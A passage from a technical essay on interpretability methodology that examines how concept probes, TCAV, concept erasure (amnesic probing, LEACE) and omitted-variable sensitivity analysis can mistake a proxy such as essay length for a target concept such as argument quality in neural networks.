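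Diabetes is unrelated to how many carbohydrates the patients eat at breakfast, and 15% of them have it. With a noise standard deviation of 10, a glucose reading of 135 after 60 grams of carbohydrates implies a 66% probability of diabetes. After 100 grams, the same reading implies only 0.3%, because the larger breakfast explains the high glucose. High carbohydrate intake therefore gets negative Shapley values, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

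Blood sugar is a collider, affected by both diabetes and breakfast, so holding it at an observed value makes the two correlated. Martin and Haufe replace the observed value with an intervention. If someone sets the patient's blood sugar to 135 directly, it no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast. Knowing what the patient ate then doesn't change the probability of diabetes, so the carbohydrates get a value of 0.

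The method requires a correct causal diagram, which an analyst may not have. Its attributions also describe diabetes rather than the model. A diagnostic model should use the carbohydrates, and an attribution of 0 would hide that it does.

### From scores to effects inside a network

Researchers who study language models often use association scores to find sparse-autoencoder features, which they then change to alter the model's behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows how much a feature's score can differ from the effect of changing it. In the paper's simplest example, two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0.

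They compare the regression's prediction with the effect estimated from the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when each activation changes slightly. The gap between the two consists of exactly three parts:

- The regression fits a straight line across different prompts, whose slope may differ from the model's local slope.
- Other activations vary with the one in the regression, but the researcher's edit leaves them alone or changes different ones. This is the omitted-variable term.
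- The size of an edit may vary with the model's sensitivity to it. This happens when the researcher removes a feature that is active on some prompts and not on others.

Guo and colleagues tested four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For features that one discovery method had selected, the median gradient effect was only 3% to 5% of the regression coefficient. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression fell below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. It used only the last position in the text, where many of the features were never active.

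The gradient matched the measured effects of small changes along a feature's direction almost exactly, but it was off by more than half in most cases when the change was five times as large as the feature's highest observed activation. A gradient is therefore good evidence about the effects of small changes along a stated direction, but the analyst still has to show that the direction represents the intended concept.

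### Concept attribution with TCAV

Most language models have no separate input for argument quality, so marginal Shapley values cannot credit it directly. *TCAV* (testing with concept activation vectors) instead uses a direction in a layer's activations. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the steps.

1. Train a linear probe for the concept. Its weight vector is the *concept activation vector*, or CAV.
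2. For each example of an output class, use the gradient to check whether a small step along the CAV raises the score for that class.
3. Report the share of examples for which it does. This share is the TCAV score.
4. Compare it with the scores of CAVs trained on random examples.

The gradient correctly measures how the model responds to a step along the CAV. The CAV itself may point partly towards a proxy, as the earlier section on testing probes derived. With perpendicular unit directions a for argument and b for length, and labels that correlate at 0.8, the difference of class means points along a + 0.8b. If the output rises by α per unit step along a and by β per unit step along b, then

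rise per step along a + 0.8b = α + 0.8β

This is the omitted-variable formula again. For a grader that uses only length, α is 0 and β is 1, so the rise is 0.8. Because the rise is positive for every essay, argument gets a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible. In this linear example, a random direction is equally likely to score 0 or 1, but the argument direction scores 1 each time the analyst retrains it on similar data, so comparing it with random concepts does not reveal the error.

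The error can also have the opposite sign. If the grader rewards argument by 0.5 and penalises length by 1, the rise is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The TCAV score for argument is then 0, the same score it would have if the grader penalised good arguments.

Since the score counts only the sign of each change, even slight contamination of the CAV can produce an extreme result. A CAV of a + 0.01b also gives the argument concept a score of 1 in the grader that uses only length. Analysts should report the size of the rise along the CAV as well as the score, and compare it with the rise along the proxy's direction.

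TCAV can work well when the concepts are separable. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment by TCAV's inventors that used pictures of objects such as cabs, some with a caption naming the object. Some of the models relied on the caption and others on the picture. People who saw heatmaps of important pixels correctly identified which one a model used 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. People who saw TCAV scores were almost always right. The researchers knew both candidate concepts in advance, which is much easier than having an unnamed proxy.

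### Corrected and disentangled concept vectors

A CAV from a classifier can contain suppressors as well as proxies. Frederik Pahde and colleagues address this with Pattern-CAV, which applies the idea of patterns and is fitted by predicting the activations from the concept label rather than the label from the activations. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) describes Pattern-CAVs as more robust to noise.

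For a single yes-or-no concept, this regression gives the difference of class means, so the Pattern-CAV for argument is a + 0.8b, which has 0.8 units of length for each unit of argument. In the earlier example with equal noise in both signals, a least-squares probe had only 0.47. Correcting for suppressors can therefore make contamination by a proxy worse.

Erogullari and colleagues start from Pattern-CAVs and try to separate them. They fit the vectors for all the labelled concepts together and add a penalty when two of them are not perpendicular:

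total loss = loss of the Pattern-CAVs + weight × squared deviation from perpendicular

They tested this on photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. Attributes that often occur together, such as beards and moustaches, initially had similar CAVs. After training with the penalty, the CAVs were almost perpendicular, and their average AUC was only slightly lower. Too large a penalty reduced the average AUC sharply.

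A high AUC cannot rule out a proxy, so the tests of what the vectors do are more informative. In a model that generates faces, moving along the ordinary necktie vector also added moustaches and glasses, while moving along the separated vector added mainly a necktie. But these results come from selected pictures rather than a measurement over many faces.

In another experiment, a classifier learned to detect blond hair from photographs in which 40% of the blond cases and 0.5% of the others had an artificial timestamp. A white box appeared in half of the photographs with a timestamp and in a tenth of the rest. Removing the timestamp's ordinary vector from the activations slightly improved accuracy on photographs with timestamps but substantially lowered it on clean ones. Removing the separated vector gave good accuracy on both.

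Making the vectors perpendicular does not always recover the right directions. For argument and length, the contaminated vectors are a + 0.8b and b + 0.8a, and the closest perpendicular pair of unit vectors is a and b, which is correct. But if length moves the activations twice as strongly as argument does, the closest pair leaves about 0.33 units of length in the argument vector, down from 1.6. Argument would then still get a TCAV score of 1 for a grader that uses only length.

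The true directions may also overlap, as Klein's directions for service and food did. Suppose the argument vector a has a cosine of 0.7 with another vector b, and a grader's response is 1 to b and 0 to a, so it ignores argument quality. To make the argument vector perpendicular to b, the analyst subtracts 0.7b from it. The grader's response to the new vector is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, which looks like a penalty for good arguments.

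An analyst who has labels for both concepts can avoid this assumption by regressing the activations on the two labels together. The coefficients on argument then estimate a, whether or not a and b are perpendicular, and the TCAV calculation for this grader gives 0. As in any long regression, the correlation makes these coefficients less precise, and errors in the length labels would leave some of the contamination.

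## How strong an unmeasured proxy would have to be

Regressing on argument and length together removes the error that comes from length, but not the error from a proxy that nobody has labelled, and a text has far more properties than anyone can label. A probe for lying on Gemma 4 passed the tests for all three proxies that researchers had named, then failed when the model played a character. ICON left about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer of the skin-cancer classifiers unexplained, so unmeasured features could usually account for much of the variance.

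Economists and epidemiologists handle this with *sensitivity analysis*. They calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result, then argue about whether such a variable is likely to exist. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues did this for smoking and lung cancer. They found that a hidden factor would have had to be implausibly strong to explain away the link, as Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*.

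### The bias as two shares of variance

The basic formula, effect times slope, is awkward for an unknown variable because both numbers depend on the variable's units. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite it with two partial R² values. Call the unmeasured proxy Z, and let

R²(Y) = the share of the output's variance that Z explains, out of what T and the measured controls leave over

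R²(T) = the share of T's variance that Z explains, out of what the measured controls leave over

The size of the bias is then

√( R²(Y) × R²(T) / (1 − R²(T)) ) × s(Y) / s(T)

where s(Y) and s(T) are the standard deviations of those two leftovers. In the running example with length unmeasured, R²(Y) is 1, R²(T) is 0.64, s(Y) is 0.6 and s(T) is 1. The bias is √(0.64/0.36) × 0.6 = 0.8, as before.

R²(Y) cannot exceed 1, but R²(T)/(1 − R²(T)) has no upper limit. A proxy that is almost indistinguishable from the target can therefore cause a large bias even if it explains little of the output. The formula also covers many unmeasured proxies acting together, including nonlinear effects and interactions. A group of proxies causes at most as much bias as a single proxy with the same R²(Y) and R²(T).

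### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the result in one number, the *robustness value*. It is the share that Z would have to explain of both leftovers to bring the estimate to zero. Let R² now be the partial R² of the target with the output, and f² = R²/(1 − R²). The bias equals the whole estimate when R²(Y) × R²(T)/(1 − R²(T)) = f². Setting both shares equal to RV gives RV²/(1 − RV) = f², and solving for RV gives

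RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Suppose argument quality has a partial R² of 0.10 with the grade after controlling for length and spelling. Then f² is 0.111 and the robustness value is about 0.28. An unmeasured proxy could account for the whole estimate if it explains 28% of the remaining variance in both argument quality and the grade, which means a correlation of about 0.53 with each residual. A proxy that explains less than 28% of both could not account for the whole estimate. If it explains more than 28% of one and less than 28% of the other, the analyst needs the full formula, which gives these combinations for an estimate of zero.

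| Share of the grade's leftover that Z explains | Share of argument's leftover that it must explain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 28% | 28% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 69% |

The first row is Cinelli and Hazlett's extreme scenario, and its second figure always equals the target's own partial R². They think this scenario is needlessly cautious for most studies, where much of the outcome is noise. It is more realistic for a trained model. If the grader computes the grade from the text without randomness, all the variation in the grade that argument and the controls leave unexplained comes from other properties of the text or from nonlinear effects of the measured ones.

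In the running example, the whole estimate for argument is false, even though its robustness value of 0.71 seems very safe. That value follows from argument's R² of 0.64 with the grade when length is unmeasured. Length explains only 64% of the variance in argument, but it explains 100% of the variance in the grade that argument leaves unexplained.

Statistical significance doesn't show that an effect is robust. f² equals the coefficient's squared t-value divided by the regression's degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of cases). A t-value of 4 with 100 degrees of freedom gives a robustness value of 0.33, but with 100,000 it gives only 0.013. Researchers who study models can often generate thousands of examples, so they will often find effects that are highly significant but very fragile.

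### Measured concepts as benchmarks

Whether 0.28 is high depends on what else could be in the text. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the unmeasured variable with measured ones. Their example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people who had been physically harmed in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace. The robustness value was 13.9% for reducing the estimate to zero and 7.6% for making it statistically insignificant.

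Attackers had little information about individuals, but they singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village. An unmeasured variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the residual variance in attitudes and 1% of the residual variance in harm. It would reduce the estimated effect of harm on attitudes to 77% of its original size. A variable three times as strong would reduce it to 32%, and the result might no longer be statistically significant.

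The essay analyst could use length in the same way. Suppose length explains 10% of the variance in argument that spelling leaves unexplained, and 10% of the variance in the grade that spelling and argument leave unexplained. The next table applies Cinelli and Hazlett's bounds to the estimate with a robustness value of 0.28.

| Strength of Z compared with length | Share of argument's leftover | Share of the grade's leftover, at most | Part of the estimate it could remove |
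|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11% | 14% | 40% |
| Twice | 22% | 29% | 86% |
| Three times | 33% | 44% | All of it, and reverse the sign |

The analyst then has to judge whether the essays could have an unlabelled property that matters two or three times as much as length. Cinelli and Hazlett set no threshold for a good robustness value, because this judgement depends on how well the analyst knows the data.

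### How benchmarks mislead

The bounds in the table are slightly higher than length's own 10%, and the difference becomes large with stronger variables. Suppose argument is the sum of length, formality and a component unique to it, and the grade is the sum of length, formality and noise, where all the components are independent with variance 1. Argument has no effect on the grade, but it gets a coefficient of 0.50 because the analyst has measured length and not formality.

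Formality is exactly like length, and it explains all of argument's coefficient. An analyst who gives Z the figures observed for length would miss this. Length explains 33% of the variance in argument and appears to explain 10% of the variance in the grade that argument leaves unexplained. With those figures for Z, the coefficient falls only to 0.31, which wrongly suggests that a proxy like length could not explain the result. The correct figures for formality are 50% and 33%. They differ from length's partly because the analyst has already removed length from argument, so formality's share is of a smaller remainder. Argument also stands in for the missing formality in the regression, which distorts length's coefficient. The bounds from Cinelli and Hazlett correct for both problems and give a coefficient of 0.

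Even correct bounds require a difficult judgement because, as Basu (2023) points out in *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias*, they apply only to the part of the unmeasured variable that the measured controls do not predict. An analyst worried about formality, for example, has to judge how much the part of it that length and spelling do not predict matters. Basu also finds that comparing total R² values can lead to a different conclusion from comparing partial ones, and that the total was the more cautious choice in Basu's examples.

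The comparison also assumes that measured variables are a guide to unmeasured ones. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the literature gives no inherent reason to believe this. An analyst can also abuse the comparison by choosing a weak benchmark, such as spelling when length is available, which makes any result look robust. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), judging whether a damaging violation is plausible is among the hardest parts of any sensitivity analysis.

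### Oster's measure of coefficient stability

Economists more often use an older approach, which Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber formalised in 2005 and Emily Oster extended in 2019. It starts from the idea that if adding controls raises R² a lot but barely changes the coefficient, adding the missing variables would probably not change it much either.

Suppose argument alone has a coefficient of 0.50 and an R² of 0.25, and that adding the measured controls lowers the coefficient to 0.40 and raises R² to 0.45. If adding all the missing variables would raise R² to 0.65, the usual adjustment assumes that the coefficient falls by another 0.10, to 0.30. If adding them would raise R² to 1, as it might for a grader without randomness, the coefficient falls to about 0.13.

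The adjustment assumes that δ, the strength of selection on unmeasured variables relative to measured ones, equals 1. Researchers usually also report the δ that would make the coefficient zero, and call the result robust if the absolute value of that δ is above 1.

In *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, Masten and Poirier (2026) show that reversing a coefficient's sign can take a much smaller δ than making it zero. They reanalysed a study of how social capital affected the rise of the Nazi party. A δ of 32 in absolute value was needed to make the coefficient exactly zero, but a δ of 0.586 was enough to make it negative. This is possible because up to three coefficients can fit the same δ, so the estimate can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.

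They prove that the δ needed to reverse the sign is never above 1, so no result is robust to a change of sign by the usual cutoff. This happens because Oster's method allows near-perfect collinearity, where the omitted variable and the measured controls together almost determine the variable of interest. As the collinearity becomes closer to perfect, the bias grows without limit while δ approaches 1. Researchers can avoid the problem by also limiting how large the bias may be, but they then have to defend the limit. In a review of 58 published applications, distinguishing between an estimate reaching zero and changing sign altered the conclusion about robustness in most cases. Cinelli and Hazlett's method limits the collinearity directly, so the estimate begins to reverse at the same proxy strength that brings it to zero.

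A second criticism is that δ does not measure what its users think. For one measured and one unmeasured variable, uncorrelated and standardised, δ is

(Z's effect on T / the control's effect on T) ÷ (Z's effect on Y / the control's effect on Y)

δ is 1 whether formality has ten times or one-tenth the effect of length on both argument and the grade.

Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, give a more general test for parameters that compare the importance of unmeasured variables with that of measured ones. If a random half of a long list of variables is measured, the parameter should be close to 1, and it should rise as more of the list goes unmeasured. Cinelli and Hazlett's parameters pass both tests, but Oster's δ can converge to any number if the measured and unmeasured variables are correlated. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias*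 (2022) offers another alternative that lets the researcher state how strongly the omitted variable may correlate with the controls.

### How controls magnify the remaining bias

A control that is correlated with the target but not with the omitted variable multiplies the bias by the variance inflation factor, as in the earlier example of a small omitted influence. Suppose an unmeasured proxy causes a bias of 0.3, and the analyst then controls for the assigned topic, which explains 64% of the variation in argument but is unrelated to the proxy and has no effect on the grade. The bias rises to 0.3/0.36 = 0.83. Post-double-selection would keep the topic because it predicts argument, so the method can increase the bias when an important proxy is missing from the candidates.

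Dalal and colleagues study controls that are noisy measurements of the hidden variable, like the fluency ratings in the section on joint estimation. They show that

remaining bias = effect of Z × error variance × slope of T on the control / leftover variance of T

For the fluency ratings, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.64 / 0.488 = 0.33, the same false coefficient as before. An analyst can compute the ratio of the last two quantities without knowing Z and compare it between datasets. When the ratio is higher, the same hidden variable, measured equally well, causes more bias. The result assumes that the control's error is unrelated to T, and without that assumption even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Controlling for the ratings still helps, because the false coefficient would be 0.80 without them.

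Their example is smoking in America. In a national health survey from 1971–74, a model that used age, race, education and poverty to predict who smoked had an AUC of 0.61 for men and 0.65 for women. In 2015–16, the AUC was about 0.70 for both. Smoking has become more closely tied to social position, so a study of smoking and lung cancer that uses recent data is more vulnerable to bias from social circumstances that such measures miss.

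The ratio rose far more, from almost zero to between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value. The coefficient on the poverty index grew by a factor of several hundred for each sex, so I suspect the two surveys recorded the index on different scales. The AUC, which does not depend on the scale, suggests a smaller change.

They also simulated two studies with robustness values of 0.83 and 0.84. In the first, the hidden variable explained over 99% of the remaining variation in the exposure, and the estimated effect was 3.48 when the truth was 2.4. In the second, it explained about 7%, and the estimate was 3.32 when the truth was 3. Both effects were real and neither bias came close to accounting for the whole estimate, so the robustness values were not wrong. But nearly equal robustness values can accompany very different errors in the size of an effect.

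### Omitted variables in language models

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applies similar bounds to a language model's performance on data unlike the data at hand. The usual method of estimating this performance gives more weight to the available examples that resemble the new ones. It cannot correct for variables outside the text, such as who wrote it, or for information in the text that the numerical representation loses.

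Their bound on the resulting error is the product of three quantities. The analyst can estimate two of them from the data, namely how badly the representation predicts the outcome and how much the weights vary, but has to assume the third, which is the strength of the omitted variables. To choose a plausible value for it, they suggest dropping some known features and measuring how much this matters, which is benchmarking again.

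Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on competition mathematics problems and two altered versions, one that changed only surface details such as the numbers and one that changed the logic. The usual method overestimated the model's performance on both altered versions, and by more when the logic had changed. They then raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the bound matched the true performance. They did this with several representations of the problems, from word lists to GPT-4.1 itself. The required strength was greater for the changed logic with every representation, and was lowest with GPT-4.1.

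Lin and colleagues conclude that the method can show whether a model has learned a specific concept "without targeted probing tasks". This goes further than the evidence. The method gives one figure for everything the representation misses and does not identify which concept is missing. Lin and colleagues also expected the original problems to be in GPT-4.1's training data, so the model may have distinguished the two sets by familiarity rather than logic.

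They also trained small models to do well under the worst case that the bound allows. Raising the assumed strength improved performance on the new data up to a point and then harmed it, both on ratings of how positive a sentence is and on hate speech. The best value was about 0.8 for the sentence ratings and 0.06 for hate speech, so a value that suits one dataset can be useless for another.

### Applying the bounds to a probe or an attribution

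No published study appears to have used these bounds to test a probe or a claim that a model uses a concept. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) comes closest. It estimates the effect of one attribute of a text, using an embedding to represent the rest of the text, and reports a robustness value. It finds that a more detailed embedding omits less information but can also predict the attribute so well that few comparable texts remain.

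For attributions, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues put bounds on a feature's importance when other features are missing (*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, 2025). They collect all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one and report the range of importance across them. In data on loan defaults, the percentage of a borrower's accounts with a balance looked important on its own but not after they added other features. Their bounds describe how the outcome depends on the features in the world, not how one trained model computes its output. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide confounding among measured variables and leaves unmeasured ones to sensitivity analysis.

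An analysis of the essay grader could go as follows.

1. Regress the grade on argument and every suitable measured control. To study a probe, use its score on new essays as the outcome. To study what a layer encodes, use an activation.
2. Compute the robustness value. With 2,000 essays and two controls, a t-value of 14.9 for argument gives the 0.28 from earlier. The free software that Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett describe in *sensemakr* does this and draws the full range of combinations.
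3. Report the extreme scenario next to it, here 10%.
4. Compute bounds from the strongest measured proxies, singly and as a group.
5. Name the unlabelled properties most likely to exceed those bounds.

The analyst would have to defend the assumption that the missing variable is a proxy and not a mediator. The best-measured controls must also include some of the strongest ones, because otherwise the benchmarks are not very informative. Measurement error in the controls counts as an unmeasured variable too. With the noisy fluency ratings, for example, the false coefficient of 0.33 has a robustness value of 0.44, even though true fluency explains it completely.

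The formulas also apply to a linear effect. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends them to flexible models. In its application to consumer demand, omitted variables that explained only 1% to 2% of the otherwise unexplained variation could have changed the conclusion about how demand responds to price.

Finally, texts that share a template are not independent evidence. If 2,000 essays come from 20 templates and all essays from a template have the same label for argument, the analyst effectively has 20 comparisons. For data like these, *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) computes the shares of variance from the averages of each group, which here is a template.

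## Separating concept from proxy by intervention and new data

A researcher studying a neural network that grades essays can run it on the same essay twice and change one thing the second time. Any difference in the grade must come from that change, because everything else is identical. Economists can often only bound the effect of an unmeasured proxy, because they can't rerun history with one thing changed.

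The analyst can change the text, as Klein did with the reviews, or the activations. Changing the activations avoids having to rewrite an argument while keeping everything else in the text the same. But the analyst has to know which direction to change, and usually finds it by training a probe on labelled examples. The experiment reliably shows what that direction does, but whether the direction represents the intended concept still depends on the examples used to train the probe.

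In the TCAV example, the difference of class means for argument pointed along a + 0.8b, where a and b are the directions for argument and length. Adding this vector to an essay's activations also moves them along the length direction, so the grade rises even if the grader ignores argument. A comparison with random directions does not reveal that the increase came from length.

### Amnesic probing

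Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete a concept instead of adding it. If a model uses the concept for a task, the deletion should make it worse at the task. They delete the concept by *iterative nullspace projection*:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation vector the directions that the classifier uses, so that it can no longer tell the cases apart.
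3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier scores within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.
5. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the model and measure the change in its output.

They applied this to BERT's last layer, where the only remaining step is to predict each word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

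| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
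| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The last two rows are clear examples of concepts that a probe can decode but the rest of the model does not need. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed the phrase boundaries, so the result applies only to this point in the model.

They also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the first row is weak evidence for this. BERT's layers are 768 numbers wide, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in a layer. Removing the same number of random directions lowers accuracy by 82 points, compared with 87 for the targeted removal. In a second experiment, where BERT had to predict hidden words, the count of removed directions reached 820, more than the layer has, and accuracy fell to 4.67%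 after either kind of removal.

The evidence for part of speech is stronger, since removing information about the coarse labels causes a loss 28 points larger than random removal does. But part of speech correlates closely with the identity of the word, which BERT has to predict. Deleting everything that distinguishes nouns from verbs also deletes some of what distinguishes "dog" from "run".

Elazar and colleagues added a control for this problem. They gave the model the correct label back, retrained the word-prediction layer and checked whether accuracy recovered. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, slightly above the original figure, because retraining helps by itself. However, recovery does not rule out a proxy. Suppose deleting argument, T, from the essay grader turns length, P, into P − 0.8T. With T back among its inputs, a retrained last layer can add 0.8T and recover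 length exactly, so the grades return to normal even though the original grader never used argument.

### Linear erasure with LEACE

Iterative projection often removes more than necessary. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change that achieves *linear guardedness*, meaning that no linear predictor of the concept can do better than a constant guess. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, after transforming the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

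For a single concept, the method comes down to four steps.

1. Compute c, the list of covariances between each activation and the concept.
2. Fit a least-squares probe for the concept.
3. Rescale the probe's score, t, so that its covariance with the concept is 1.
4. Subtract c × t from the activations, measured from their averages.

Subtracting c × t from the activations leaves no linear information about the concept, because both have covariance c with it. An even smaller edit is possible if the analyst has a concept label for every case. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the smallest edit in that setting replaces the activations with their residuals from a regression on the concept, plus a constant.

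Return to standardised argument and length with a correlation of 0.8, and a layer that holds aT + bP without noise. The covariance c is a + 0.8b and the probe recovers T exactly, so

erased layer = aT + bP − (a + 0.8b)T = b(P − 0.8T)

The erasure removes argument, but it also removes 64% of the variance in length. The table shows how different ways of erasing argument affect a grader that uses only length.

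| Method and essays used to fit it | What the layer still holds | Effect on the grades |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection, correlated essays | Nothing | Every essay gets the same grade |
| LEACE, correlated essays | P − 0.8T | New grades explain 36% of the variance in the old ones |
| LEACE, uncorrelated essays | P | None |

Iterative projection removes the argument direction in its first round. Length still predicts argument, so the second round removes length too. LEACE also removes length if the layer holds only length, as in the original running example, because the length direction is then the only one that predicts argument. In both cases, an analyst would see a large change in the grades and wrongly conclude that the grader uses argument.

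A better algorithm cannot avoid this on correlated data. Length predicts argument with an R² of 0.64, so argument remains partly predictable as long as the layer keeps length intact. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the activations' covariance with a second variable. Here it would have to multiply P − 0.8T by 2.8, and the result would still correlate with true length at only 0.6.

To test whether the model uses argument, we need an edit that changes only the argument direction. The practical way to get one is to fit the eraser on essays where argument and length are uncorrelated, as in the last row of the table. After this edit, argument can still be decoded from length in ordinary essays.

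Linear erasure can also remove too little. A nonlinear probe may still recover the concept, and later layers of a network can compute nonlinear functions too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that equal class averages do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5 for every linear score. If the grades don't change after erasure, the analyst should check whether a nonlinear probe can still recover the concept.

### Complete and selective interventions

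Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. *Completeness* is how fully an intervention changes the target concept, and *selectivity* is how little it changes other concepts. They define *reliability* as the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

The test case was BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "the boy with the keys (lock/locks) the door". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys", which should not affect the choice.

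To measure the two concepts after an intervention, they trained separate *validation probes* on sentences in which the two numbers were statistically independent. Otherwise, a probe for the subject's number might have relied on the nearby noun's number and made a contaminated intervention look complete. They built the interventions from data that kept the natural correlation, as most analysts would.

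The table gives each method's scores in BERT's last layer, at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations across linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Shifts activations to change a nonlinear probe's answer | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative projection | Deletes linear information | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
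| RLACE | Deletes as small a linear subspace as possible | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

For FGSM, a selectivity of 0.40 means changing the subject's grammatical number also changed the validation probe's output for the other noun by 60% of the largest possible amount. For iterative projection, a completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave either singular or plural an average probability of about 83%, rather than the 50% expected from full deletion.

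The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. For each method, stronger settings eventually reduced selectivity.

The low scores for deletion may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so deletion creates activations unlike any the validation probes were trained on. Changing singular to plural produces activations closer to those of a real sentence, which is also a reason to prefer swapping a concept's value to deleting it.

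More reliable interventions usually did more damage to BERT's verb choices, which Canby and colleagues take as support for their measure. But the nonlinear methods did the most damage at settings beyond their most reliable one, where they changed the target almost completely but also changed the other noun much more than at the most reliable setting. A very unselective edit can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method with perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and higher reliability than three older methods on all but one of its grammatical tasks.

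### Decodable directions that do not drive behaviour

An intervention can also fail because the model barely responds to the direction the probe found. Several studies from 2026 find this in language models. For example, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features that determine a probe's score are mostly different from those that drive the generated text (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026).

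In the truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for features that also ranked high for the model's answers. Removing the second group changed the model's behaviour more than removing the first.

Part of the mismatch came from ranking features by direction alone, since a feature can align perfectly with a probe but almost never be active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned features.

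Even the features that changed many answers may not represent truth. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence for truth, but they had told the model to answer wrongly, so evidence that a statement is true should have pushed it towards "False". The features may instead represent a tendency to answer "True", which in ordinary use often coincides with the statement being true.

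*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tries to build the causal requirement into the probe by restricting it to the directions that most affect the model's later computation. Compared with an ordinary probe, median accuracy falls only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering along the probe's direction works much better. This implies that much of what an ordinary probe uses is unnecessary for prediction and doesn't help with steering.

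This method excludes inert directions but not proxies. In the grader that returns length, the length direction has the largest effect on the grade, and length predicts argument with an R² of 0.64. A probe for argument restricted to influential directions would therefore pick out the length direction, and steering along it would change the grades very effectively.

A similar ambiguity affects *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), in which a probe could predict a model's errors on medical questions, but steering along a fixed direction did not correct them. Erasing the error direction with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which the paper takes as ruling out a purely correlational explanation. The drop does show that something in that direction affects accuracy, but it could be a correlate of error, such as question difficulty, which erasure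 would also damage.

### New data in which concept and proxy come apart

All these methods work better with examples in which the target varies without the proxy. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If sentiment and topic, for example, always change together in the data, a method can recover only their mixture. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

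Rane and colleagues separated binge drinking from sex, its proxy, by retraining a brain-scan network on people whose sex did not correlate with it. For a language model, writing new prompts is usually easier than retraining, and researchers have written such prompts for truth and harmfulness, two concepts that matter to safety.

### Truth and negation

Many truth probes are trained on simple statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The target is whether the statement is true, and one possible proxy is whether it would be true without the word "not". In a dataset with no negated statements, the two are perfectly correlated. On negated statements, they have opposite values. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but "Paris is in Japan" is false.

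Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed a model of the activations in 2024 that makes this precise. In the notation used here, with T for truth and P for the truth of the claim without "not", both coded as +1 or −1,

activations = average for the set + gT + hP

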